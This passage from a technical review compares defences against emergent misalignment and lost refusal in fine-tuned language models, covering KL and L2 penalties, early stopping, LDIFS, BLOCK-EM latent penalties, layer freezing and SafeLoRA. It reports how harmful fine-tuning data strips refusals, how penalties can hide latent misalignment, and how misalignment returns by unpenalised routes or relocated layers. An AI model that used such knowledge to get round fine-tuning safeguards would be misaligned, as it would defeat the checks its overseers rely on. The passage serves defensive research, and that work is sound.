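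A large enough λ would prevent misalignment along with all other learning. In practice, it is uncertain whether, as λ rises, misalignment disappears before the model stops learning the customer's task. Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiments give some reason for pessimism, because full fine-tuning moved the model's activations further than a rank-1 adapter did and still produced far less misalignment. That distance is between activations rather than weights, but the result shows that a model that moves less isn't always safer.

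A penalty that seems to prevent misalignment might only hide it. With a weaker KL penalty, Turner and colleagues trained models that gave no misaligned answers at first. Broad misalignment appeared when they scaled up the fine-tuned parameters, so the models had learned the harmful direction but had not moved far enough along it for the behaviour to show. An L2 penalty could plausibly have the same effect, because it shortens the update without necessarily changing its direction. Any test of a distance penalty could check for this simply by scaling up the update.

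### A comparison from factual forgetting

The closest direct comparison between penalties on weights and penalties on outputs concerns factual forgetting rather than misalignment. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied how a model that learns new facts begins to give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 questions that it could already answer reliably and 8,000 that it could not. Accuracy on held-out questions that the model had known before training peaked at about 93% early on, while it was learning the question format, and fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. The researchers tried several ways to prevent the decline, and the table gives the best setting they found for each.

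| Method | Held-out known facts answered correctly | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 penalty toward a snapshot | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Self-distillation is a KL penalty toward an earlier snapshot of the same model. It recovered about 13 percentage points, while constraints on the weights recovered at most about 5. Stronger constraints on the weights blocked learning. Elastic weight consolidation could raise held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues didn't have the original training data, so they had to estimate each weight's importance from a sample of known facts. Their results may therefore understate what the method could do with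 better data.

The L2 penalty in this test differs slightly from L2-SP because it pulls the weights toward a snapshot from early in fine-tuning rather than toward the initial weights. The choice of snapshot can matter a great deal. When the researchers tried different snapshots for self-distillation, the initial model gave the slowest learning and the lowest held-out accuracy, perhaps because the penalty then also hindered learning the question format. Their snapshot came from a first stage of training on known facts only. A provider with an unknown dataset has no such clean first stage, and a snapshot from training on bad medical advice might already be misaligned.

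A simple model of memory explains why the constraints on weights did so poorly. Suppose that a weight matrix stores each fact by linking an internal vector for its subject, the key k, to an output direction for its answer. One training step on a new fact j adds a rank-one update,

ΔW = η(u − ū)kⱼᵀ,

where η is the learning rate, u is the output direction of the new answer and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The disturbance to an old fact with key kₕ is proportional to the overlap kⱼ·kₕ. The norm of the update is η‖u − ū‖‖kⱼ‖, which doesn't involve kₕ at all. Two updates can therefore have the same norm and do very different amounts of damage.

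The researchers used invented places to confirm that overlap plays a role. One dataset gave the places realistic city names, such as "Bergadena", and another gave them random codes. After learning 10,000 facts about the places with realistic names, the model lost 10.3 points of accuracy on real places, compared with 2.1 points for the coded names. With a million facts, it lost 39 points for the realistic names and at most 4 for the codes. In the experiment with 10,000 facts and realistic names, an L2 penalty left the accuracy loss near 10 points, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

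The effect of the output penalty also depended on which tokens it covered. Restricting it to the 76 most probable tokens at each position cut forgetting to about 3 points, while restricting it to 76 random tokens left forgetting at about 10 points.

The medical experiments of Turner and colleagues show a similar mismatch. The broad solution had the smaller norm, but it changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as the narrow solution did, even on medical questions. This gives some reason to expect that penalising changes in outputs would also work better against emergent misalignment than penalising distance in weights. The argument is by analogy, though, since a model can forget facts without becoming malicious.

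### Stopping early

Training for less time also limits how far the weights can move. In the quadratic example, after t steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the weights have covered a fraction of about 1 − e^(−ηht) of the full move along a direction with curvature h. When ηt = 1, this fraction is more than 99.9% for curvature 10 and 9.5% for curvature 0.1. These fractions are close to those for an L2 penalty with λ = 1, and both methods allow more of the move along high-curvature directions. Stopping early therefore helps only if the model learns the task before it learns the misalignment.

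Models fine-tuned on insecure code usually seem to learn most of the task before they become misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, researchers trained 12 open models with LoRA and saved checkpoints throughout. For each run that ended in emergent misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly less aligned than a twin trained on secure code. By that checkpoint, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task across seven runs. The results ranged from 75% to 100%, with five runs reaching at least 90%.

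The figure may be somewhat too high. A checkpoint counted as safe if the difference from its twin had a p-value of 0.05 or more, but a real difference can produce such a p-value if it is too small for the test to detect. The search started from the end of training and took the first checkpoint that passed, so one chance pass late in a run could raise the score.

Training on bad medical advice gave a much worse result. All 12 models became misaligned, and on average the training loss had completed only 38.6% of its total fall at the last safe checkpoint. None of the 11 models with a safe checkpoint had reached 90% by then, and the twelfth had no safe checkpoint. The percentages for code and medicine aren't strictly comparable, because the code experiment measured skill at the task and the medical one measured training loss. But the difference is large, and it is consistent with the finding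 that broad misalignment is an efficient way to fit bad medical advice. An efficient solution should appear early in training, before a limit on distance can exclude it.

A lower learning rate has a similar effect, and customers can use it without access to checkpoints. With GPT-4o, the researchers tried only one reduced rate, 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task, and the alignment gap between it and the model trained on secure code shrank by 76.5%.

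Zhang and colleagues looked for a better trade-off between training loss and alignment by changing how the learning rate rises and falls during training. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the rate in the hope of reaching a different solution. They compared the runs to find pairs where one had both lower training loss and better alignment. The largest alignment advantage in such a pair was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on the 24 standard question prompts. It shrank to about 4 points on 200 general questions and about 2 on 320 harmful ones, so most of it was probably noise from the small question set. Training loss predicted alignment well on the largest set, with a correlation of 0.84.

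These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Stopping early improves alignment but leaves training loss higher, while Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model could be better aligned at the same loss. Training on financial advice may also have effects more like those of training on medical advice than on code. Zhang and colleagues' result covers one model and one dataset, and none of their schedules penalised distance or behaviour outside the training domain. A well-aligned solution with similar loss could exist even if ordinary training doesn't find it, much as the narrow medical solution appeared only when a penalty was added.

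An early-stopped model may also have hidden misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested two of its models with system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be evil. Under the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the version trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained model. Early stopping protected Qwen3-235B much less. Under three adversarial prompts, 43 to 48% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21 to 27% for the secure-code version and 52 to 53% for the fully trained model.

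*BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises changes to selected internal features associated with misalignment, rather than distance from the initial weights. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued for several passes. A provider would therefore need to test a distance penalty on the longest training run it allows. Choosing when to stop training is harder still, because the method in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* compares each checkpoint with a twin trained on a harmless version of the same data, and customers don't upload a harmless version.

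## Penalising distance between internal activations

Two updates of the same size can change a model's computation by very different amounts. Suppose the first number in a layer's input is usually around 10 or −10, and the second around 0.1 or −0.1. The toy update with rows (0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0) multiplies only the first number, so it moves the layer's output by about 5. With the same entries in the second column, the rows are (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.4), and the output moves by only about 0.05. Both updates have norm 0.5, so an L2 penalty toward the initial weights is the same for both.

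The alternative is to penalise the movement of the output, ‖ΔWx‖², averaged over the inputs x. This comes to 25 for the first update and 0.0025 for the second. For a single layer, this is still a penalty on the weights, but it is heavier for changes along input directions in which the data are typically larger. In a deep network, the activations at one layer depend on all the weights before it, so the penalty for small changes in several layers is large if their effects add up and zero if they cancel.

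### LDIFS

In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a training method called LDIFS (ℓ2 distance in feature space). They studied what CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions, forgets when fine-tuned for a task such as classifying satellite photographs.

To measure forgetting, they froze the fine-tuned image model and trained a linear classifier on its activations for another dataset, such as traffic signs. They compared this classifier's accuracy with that of one trained on the original model's activations. CLIP's other way of classifying images, matching them to written class names, would have been a misleading test because fine-tuning the image half of the model can break its match with the text half even when its activations still separate the classes.

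The researchers tested six existing fine-tuning methods on ten classification tasks. All six caused forgetting, though L2-SP caused the least. After fine-tuning on satellite photographs, accuracy on the other datasets fell in every case except one, a dataset of textures under one version of L2-SP. LDIFS caused less forgetting than L2-SP and did not hurt performance on the new task. It also did better than five older methods for learning tasks in sequence. Preserving only the last layer's activations was not effective, so LDIFS uses several layers.

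This is good evidence that penalising activation distance protects knowledge in image models better than penalising weight distance does. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because the linear classifier tests whether information is still present in the activations, and a misaligned model may still represent the difference between good and bad advice while giving bad advice.

Kaczér and colleagues adapted LDIFS to language models for their comparison of defences against emergent misalignment. They applied it to the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each training step works as follows:

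1. Run the current model on a batch of fine-tuning examples and record the residual-stream vectors at every fifth layer and every token position.
2. Run the initial model on the same batch and record the same vectors. With LoRA this takes no second copy of the model, because switching off the adapter restores the initial weights.
3. Join each model's vectors end to end into one long vector, x_θ for the current model and x_θ₀ for the initial one.
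4. Add λ times the squared distance between them to the loss, giving L(θ) + λ‖x_θ − x_θ₀‖², and update the current model's weights.

Using every fifth layer instead of all of them saves memory.

### Limits of a uniform distance

LDIFS had almost no effect on emergent misalignment in this test, and there are three possible reasons.

The squared distance weights all directions in activation space equally. If fine-tuning shifts an activation by a length of 10, with a component of length 2 along a harmful direction, the harmful component contributes only 4 to the squared distance of 100. The other 96 comes from changes that may be harmless or useful. Total distance can also be a poor indicator of harm, as it was for Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code models.

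The penalty also applies only to the fine-tuning examples, where the customer wants the model to change, so it limits change on other prompts only indirectly. This may matter less than it seems, since in CLIP a penalty on images from the new task also protected the model's ability to recognise other things. And if misalignment comes from a nearly constant shift on all prompts, as the rank-1 experiments suggest it can, some of that shift will appear on coding prompts too. A provider could also compute the distance on a fixed set of general prompts, as Turner and colleagues did when they applied their KL penalty to questions outside medicine. Kaczér and colleagues did not try this when tuning LDIFS, where they varied only λ.

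The third problem is scale. A summed activation distance grows with the number of layers, token positions and entries per vector, so the effect of a given λ depends on whether the code sums or averages the squared differences. For example, *BLOCK-EM* reports that in another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, activation vectors at layer 20 have a median length of about 14.9. Shifting such a vector by a tenth of its length gives a squared distance of about 2.2. If vectors at six layers and 300 token positions all shift by that much, the sum is about 4,000, while the average over layers, positions and the 4,096 entries of each vector is about 0.0005. The ordinary training loss per token is typically around 1, so with λ = 1 the sum would be far larger than the training loss and the average would be negligible.

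Kaczér and colleagues define the penalty as a sum, but their results look more like those of an average. When they raised λ from 0.01 to 1.0, in-domain misalignment after training on insecure code stayed between 52.5% and 53.2%, about the same as with no penalty. With the KL penalty, raising λ over the same range reduced it from 52.5% to 5.7%. A strong activation penalty on the coding examples should also have made the insecure code harder to learn. The most likely explanation is that the penalty was too weak to matter at any setting they tried, although another possibility is that the layers after the last penalised one learned the task freely. The test is therefore poor evidence about what a much stronger version of LDIFS would do.

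### Penalising selected features

*BLOCK-EM* addresses the first of these problems by penalising only a few features that affect misalignment. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The strength of each direction is called a latent. *BLOCK-EM* uses an existing autoencoder for layer 20 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and narrows its roughly 131,000 latents down to 20.

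They first fine-tuned the model on incorrect financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned. They then ran the initial and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts designed to bring out misalignment, calculated how much each latent's average value had changed, and kept the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most.

A latent can change during fine-tuning without causing bad behaviour, so the researchers next tested each candidate's causal effect. They pushed the initial model's activations along the latent's direction to see whether the model became misaligned, and pushed the misaligned model's activations the opposite way to see whether it improved. They kept the 40 best candidates from each group.

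Finally, they varied how strongly they pushed each remaining latent and recorded its effect at the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. For the main experiments, they dropped latents that lacked either effect and ranked the rest by how much each repaired the misaligned model.

The 20 chosen latents form two sets, K⁺ for those that rose during the misaligning fine-tuning and K⁻ for those that fell. Training then starts again from the initial model with a new penalty. If z is a latent's current value on some token and z₀ its value in the initial model on the same token, the penalty is

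Σ over K⁺ of max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ over K⁻ of max(0, z₀ − z)²,

averaged over the tokens of the training answers and multiplied by λ. A K⁺ latent that rises from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.09, and one that falls to 0.1 adds nothing. The other 131,000 or so latents can move in either direction at no cost.

Without the penalty, the model trained on incorrect financial advice gave misaligned answers 40% of the time on 29 held-out prompts, compared with 0% for the initial model. Setting λ to 1,000 cut the misalignment rate to 21% with almost no increase in incoherent answers. Setting it to 100,000 cut the rate to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent.

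The same 20 latents also worked for other training data. Across six domains, at λ = 13,000, they reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task, which was to give the bad advice, fell by 4.1% in relative terms. At higher λ, the reduction in misalignment reached about 95%. A larger set of 42 latents had a better trade-off, though the paper gives its reduction as 95% in one place and nearly 98% in another. The researchers repeated the whole procedure on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B and again found large reductions.

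These rates are not directly comparable with those from the standard eight questions. The judges rated severity from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as misaligned. According to the paper, its prompt sets also include jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of refusing, so the scores may reflect some loss of refusal as well as emergent misalignment. Twenty-nine prompts is a small test, but the effect is far larger than the few points that judging noise can produce, and it held across two judges and several training seeds.

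Further experiments show that the choice of latents matters. Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 that had changed most, without testing their effects, reduced it only partially. Randomly swapping latents between K⁺ and K⁻ also weakened the defence considerably, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. LDIFS does not select particular latents or take the direction of change into account.

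No single latent seems to be responsible. Misalignment dropped sharply once the penalty covered about 13 latents, but penalising only the last three added had little effect.

*BLOCK-EM* reports a better trade-off than a KL penalty and three methods based on prompts or steering, but it did not test LDIFS. Comparing the two at well-chosen penalty strengths would show how much of the gain comes from selecting features rather than from using a strong enough penalty.

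Kaczér and colleagues object to defences based on sparse autoencoders because training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute and someone must first produce a misaligned model to find the features. The transfer across domains partly answers this objection, since a provider could find the latents once for each base model and reuse them for every customer. Each training step would need one extra pass through the initial model. The provider would still need a good autoencoder for its own model, and it would be assuming that future customers' data causes misalignment through the same features.

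### Misalignment returns by another route

All these results come from a single pass through the training data. With longer training, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. With λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes.

The penalty stayed near zero throughout training, so the model had become misaligned without moving the penalised latents in the forbidden direction. The researchers considered three explanations: the latents might have changed their meaning, the layers after layer 20 might have learned to produce the misalignment by themselves, or the misalignment might be passing through layer 20 along directions that the penalty did not cover.

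The evidence that the latents kept their meanings is fairly weak. The autoencoder still reconstructed the model's layer-20 activations accurately, which shows that the dictionary as a whole still fitted, but individual latents could have changed roles.

There is stronger evidence that the later layers were not the source of the misalignment. Misalignment returned even when layers 21 to 32 were frozen, so it did not require changes to those layers. In a second test, the researchers took the model whose misalignment had returned and replaced its layer-20 activation with the initial model's for each token it generated. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later layers still had their fine-tuned weights, so they could not produce the misalignment without a signal from layer 20 or earlier.

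To look for the new route, the researchers repeated their search for latents on this model and found another 20 at layer 20 that could also induce and repair misalignment. Each latent's score is the amount of misalignment it can induce plus the amount it can repair. The new latents were weaker, averaging 14% against 24% for the original set. Penalising old and new latents together, 100 in all, kept misalignment consistently lower during longer training. This supports the third explanation, that the original 20 latents did not cover all the directions that could lead to misalignment.

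In the paper's tests on financial advice, larger sets of latents generally reduced misalignment further but also made the model worse at its narrow task, and combining a large set with a high λ could destabilise training. As a penalty covers more directions, it becomes more like LDIFS, which penalises changes in every direction at the layers it covers, whether that direction is harmful or needed for the customer's task.

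## Freezing layers and safety-critical parameters

Freezing prevents selected weights from changing, whereas a penalty only discourages changes. The procedure is to find the parameters responsible for safe behaviour, block their gradients during fine-tuning, and train the rest. Training updates each weight by following its gradient, so a weight with a blocked gradient keeps its initial value however long training lasts. Freezing is like elastic weight consolidation with an infinite penalty on some weights and none on the others.

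Freezing parameters is an attractive defence for a fine-tuning service because it needs no second copy of the model, makes training cheaper, and requires the provider to choose the frozen parameters only once for each base model.

But a frozen layer's output can still change if training changes the layers before it. The toy matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) turns the input (1, 1) into (2, 1). If training changes an earlier layer so that the input becomes (1.3, 1.4), the frozen matrix produces (2.6, 1.4). Later layers can also learn to use the frozen layer's output differently. Only experiments can show whether freezing some weights preserves the behaviour that depends on them.

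In 2024, two groups tried to prevent models from losing refusal behavior during fine-tuning, one by freezing whole layers and the other by freezing individual weights.

### Locating a band of safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers where four chat models begin to process malicious questions differently from normal ones. They put every question into the same template, which ends with a colon. The activation at the colon is therefore identical for all questions before the first layer, and any later difference comes from information the layers have carried over from the question.

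They drew random pairs from 100 normal and 100 malicious questions and measured the angle between the two activations at each layer. In the first few layers, the angle was about the same for two normal questions as for one normal and one malicious. From some middle layer onward, the angle grew faster for the mixed pairs, and then the gap levelled off. The layers where the gap widened gave a first estimate of the band. Three of the models had public versions from before safety training, and none of these showed a noticeable gap.

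To find the exact boundaries, the researchers multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a constant close to 1, such as 1.2, which strengthens those layers' influence. They then counted how many of 721 harmless questions with dangerous-sounding verbs the model refused, because these mistaken refusals were a more sensitive measure than correct ones. In Llama-2-7b-chat, mistaken refusals rose from 169 to 297 when they strengthened layers 6 to 14, but only to 189 when they also included layer 5. They chose the range that increased mistaken refusals the most. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this was layers 6 to 12 (counting from zero), or seven of the model's 32 layers.

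Which layers are identified as safety layers depends on the method. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a concurrent study, which removed layers and measured how much safety the model lost, found entirely different safety layers in Llama-2-chat. *SLDR* (2026), a later defence that restores a few layers after fine-tuning, also criticises earlier criteria for not explicitly separating layers that increase refusal from layers that reduce it.

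### What freezing the band preserved

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 ordinary examples of financial and general conversation. They counted how many of 520 malicious questions each model answered. As a control, they froze the layers before or after the band instead.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen |
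|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6% | 44% | 10% | 59% | 37% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 1% | 11% | 3% | 34% | 14% |
| gemma-2b-it | 3% | 18% | 6% | 19% | 20% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 1% | 40% | 7% | 34% | 35% |

Freezing the safety layers prevented most of the damage in all four models. The control suggests that having fewer trainable weights doesn't fully explain this. Freezing the later layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct helped much less, even though they make up 19 of its 32 layers, almost three times as many as the safety layers.

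Freezing the safety layers protected the models even more when the training answers were harmless but all began with "Sure, the answer is:", which teaches a model to comply. The share of malicious questions that the models answered rose by an average of 58 percentage points with nothing frozen and by about 3 points with the safety layers frozen.

Freezing also did little harm to performance on the customer's task. After training on the ordinary examples, three of the four models matched the reference answers slightly better with frozen layers than without, while Llama-2-7b-chat matched them somewhat worse. But these chat models could already answer such questions, so the experiment does not show whether a model with frozen layers could learn something as unfamiliar as Faroese.

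A harder test mixed 50, 100 or 200 malicious examples into 1,000 normal ones. With the safety layers frozen, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 8%, 26% and 68% of the malicious questions, compared with 26%, 54% and 94% with nothing frozen. Phi-3-mini showed the same pattern. With 200 malicious examples, both models still answered most of the malicious questions despite the freezing.

### Freezing individual weights

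Earlier that year, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, had tried to locate safety much more finely, in single entries of the weight matrices. They call these entries neurons, although the word usually refers to larger units. They collected refusals that Llama2-7B-chat had written in response to harmful requests and scored each weight w by

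|w · ∂L/∂w|,

averaged over the examples, where L is the loss on those refusals. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 would score 0.1.

Many weights that score highly on refusals also matter for ordinary language use, so the researchers excluded those that also scored highly on ordinary instructions. Removing the remaining weights, fewer than 3% of the model's total, made it comply with almost all harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six general benchmarks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally.

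In experiments by Wei and colleagues, freezing safety-critical weights did little to stop the model from complying with harmful requests after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary instruction examples and froze a growing share of the weights, starting with those most important for safety. With 10 examples and nothing frozen, the model complied with 53% of harmful requests. Freezing about 10% of the weights lowered this to 52%, and freezing 67% lowered it to 23%. With 50 examples, freezing 67% lowered it only from 91% to 85%. Wei and colleagues conclude that freezing was effective only with 10 examples and more than half of the neurons frozen.

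Removing a weight tests whether the current model can refuse without it, while freezing it tests whether keeping it intact is enough to preserve refusals when the other weights change. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism, in which case the old weights could remain unchanged but no longer affect the answer.

Li and colleagues compared this method with their own, freezing the same proportion of weights as in their band of layers. With the scattered weights frozen during ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went on to answer 44% of malicious questions, the same as with nothing frozen. With the band frozen, it answered 10%. They suggest that the scattered weights may have more to do with understanding language than with safety. The evidence in 2024 therefore favoured freezing whole layers over freezing individual weights.

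### Restoring refusal and then protecting the same layers

Lee, Lee and colleagues tested layer freezing under much tougher conditions in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026). They fine-tuned six chat models from four families, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They used rank-16 LoRA and three random seeds for each setting. Their main measure was the share of harmful requests that a model refused coherently and explicitly.

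They located refusal by trying to restore it in the damaged fine-tuned model. They ran the initial model and the damaged model on the same text and, at one layer, replaced the damaged model's activations with the initial model's, both for the prompt and for each new token of the answer. This undoes the effect of all the changes up to that layer, while the layers above keep their fine-tuned weights. If the model refuses again, the changes in the upper layers are not enough on their own to remove refusal.

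Refusal returned abruptly as the replacement moved to deeper layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, replacing the activations at layer 12 with the initial model's brought the refusal rate to at most 0.05, and replacing them at layer 15 brought it to 0.77–0.91. The initial model's rate was 0.92–0.96. As a control, the researchers inserted the initial model's activations from a harmless prompt, which restored almost no refusal. They defined the transition depth as the first measured layer at which refusal recovered to at least half of its maximum.

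The obvious defence is to freeze every layer up to that depth. Lee and colleagues froze these layers and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples. The last two columns of the table show a second measure, the share of answers that a separate safety classifier, Llama-Guard, rated unsafe.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before fine-tuning | Refusal after, with layers frozen | Unsafe after, nothing frozen | Unsafe after, with layers frozen |
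|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 |

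Refusal almost disappeared in all six models. Llama-3.1-8B stopped refusing even though more than half of its layers, including all those whose activations had seemed decisive, were identical to the initial model's. Full fine-tuning with the same layers frozen had the same result, so LoRA was not the cause.

The researchers repeated the side-by-side test on the models they had trained with frozen layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the transition had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, well above the frozen region. In the other five models, it was two to nine layers above the frozen region. When they froze only layers 0 to 5 in Llama-3.1-8B, the transition stayed at layer 15. Training damaged the middle layers unless they were frozen, in which case it damaged the upper layers.

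So finding where a model computes a behaviour does not show that protecting that part of the model will preserve the behaviour. The side-by-side test applies to one finished model, but freezing changes which solutions training can reach, so the next run may arrive at a different solution. Lee and colleagues note a parallel in research on editing facts in language models, where the layer that seems to hold a fact isn't the best layer to edit.

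The location of the transition also depends on the fine-tuning data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the transition came at layer 12 after five harmful examples and at about layer 17, on average, after 100. A provider has to decide which layers to freeze before seeing how a customer's data will affect the model.

Li and colleagues describe the safety layers as the layers that recognise malicious questions. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the initial model's activations, then applied it unchanged to the damaged models. It still scored harmful prompts higher than harmless ones in 75 to 99.5% of comparisons. Classifiers for three base models with no safety training did almost as well as those for the aligned versions, so much of this ability comes from pretraining. Li and colleagues found no gap in base models, but they compared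 overall angles, which can miss a difference confined to a few directions. A model can apparently keep the information that a request is harmful and still comply, so preserving recognition is not enough to preserve refusal.

### Why the two layer studies disagree

Lee and colleagues also tested freezing the layer bands that Li and colleagues had published, using the same four models and full fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmful examples, refusal rates fell from more than 0.92 to between 0.00 and 0.19. Freezing an equally wide band elsewhere in the model gave similar results.

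They attribute the difference to the training data, saying the original evaluation used ordinary and backdoor data (ordinary examples in which certain phrasings trigger a compliant opening). That description is incomplete, because Li and colleagues also tested a mix of 100 malicious examples among 1,000 normal ones. Freezing the band still kept Llama-2-7b-chat from answering about three quarters of malicious questions. The normal examples may have diluted the harmful ones, and the two studies also used different learning rates and harmful data. The number of harmful examples alone therefore does not determine whether freezing works.

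The result also depends on how answers are scored. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, freezing did not improve the rate of explicit refusal, but Llama-Guard rated fewer answers unsafe in all six models. The difference was small in Llama-3.1-8B and large in OLMo-2-13B. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network barely changed Llama-Guard's ratings, so the choice of layers mattered somewhat.

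The discrepancy comes from answers that contained no standard refusal phrase but that Llama-Guard classified as safe. These made up 30% of answers with the layers frozen, compared with 7% when nothing was frozen. Almost all were fluent, and two thirds included a legal or ethical warning. One model, asked for a program to steal a company's data, replied that creating such a program was highly illegal and unethical. That reply gives the user nothing harmful, though it isn't phrased as a refusal. Freezing preserved some safe behaviour that the main measure missed, but most answers were still unsafe in most of the models.

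### Small amounts of harmful data

Freezing worked much better when there was little harmful data. After fine-tuning on five harmful examples with layers 0 to 17 frozen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91 to 96% of harmful requests, about as many as before fine-tuning. It refused 16 to 24% with the last 18 layers frozen instead, and at most 5% with nothing frozen. The protection from freezing layers 0 to 17 still held after ten examples but had collapsed after 25.

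The limit varies between models. With layers frozen, OLMo-2-7B still refused 95 to 98% of harmful requests after training on 25 harmful examples, compared with 10 to 18% when nothing was frozen. After the same number of examples, Tulu-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B kept only part of their refusals. The results for Yi-1.5-9B are hard to interpret because freezing layers at the other end of the model worked nearly as well. OLMo-2-13B could not be tested this way because five or ten examples did not reliably remove its refusals even with nothing frozen.

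For a fine-tuning service, the more realistic case is a mostly legitimate dataset with a few harmful examples in it. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples with different harmful shares:

- With 5% harmful data, the frozen model kept refusal at 0.74 to 0.92, while the unfrozen model fell to between 0.00 and 0.10.
- With 15%, the frozen model's refusal was only 0.08 to 0.14.
- With 35%, it was at most 0.04.

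The frozen model learned the legitimate task in each case. At 5% harmful data, its loss on held-out answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, slightly worse than the unfrozen model's 1.44 to 1.53. Freezing did not make the model refuse harmless requests. A customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples would therefore get real protection and lose little performance. But a provider could not rely on freezing against someone who chooses how much harmful data to include.

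Freezing more layers helped only some models. When Lee and colleagues left only the last layer trainable and used 100 harmful examples, OLMo-2-13B kept refusal at 0.90 to 0.96 and OLMo-2-7B at 0.66 to 0.73. In the other four models, refusal was at most 0.11. Even where this works, a provider would need to check that one trainable layer is enough for the customer's task.

### The missing test on emergent misalignment

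All of these freezing experiments measure refusal. No published study appears to have tested layer freezing as a defence against emergent misalignment. The closest is *BLOCK-EM*, which froze layers only to trace returning misalignment.

The methods for locating safety layers would also need to change. Li and colleagues compare malicious with normal questions and then count refusals, but an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to normal questions. The side-by-side test of Lee and colleagues transfers more easily, because it needs only an initial model, a damaged model and a way to score their answers. In essentially the same test, *BLOCK-EM* replaced the activations at layer 20, and misalignment disappeared. The next step would be to freeze all the layers up to layer 20, repeat the fine-tuning on bad financial advice, and measure both general and in-domain misalignment.

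There are two reasons to expect freezing layers to give only limited protection against emergent misalignment. First, a single-layer adapter can produce it even though every other layer is frozen. Freezing most of a model is therefore not enough in general, though a well-chosen set of frozen layers might still work. Second, freezing preserved refusal in Llama-3.1-8B against only five to ten harmful examples, while the original insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, all of them bad. This comparison is only suggestive, because loss of refusal and emergent misalignment may respond differently to data.

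## SafeLoRA and later methods that project the update

Freezing a weight matrix blocks every change to it, including changes that the customer's task needs. Projection lets the matrix change, but only in certain directions. The best-known version, *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), applies the projection once, after fine-tuning. It needs no safety data or further training, only the weights of two existing models.

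SafeLoRA uses a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and the chat model that its developer made from it through instruction and safety training. Hsu and colleagues subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's and assume that the difference points in directions associated with safety. They then keep only the part of a customer's update that lies in those directions.

### The algorithm

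For each weight matrix with a LoRA update ΔW = BA, SafeLoRA takes four steps:

1. Compute the alignment matrix, V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.
2. Build a matrix that projects onto the directions in V. The exact projector is Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. The default is a cheaper approximation, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm.
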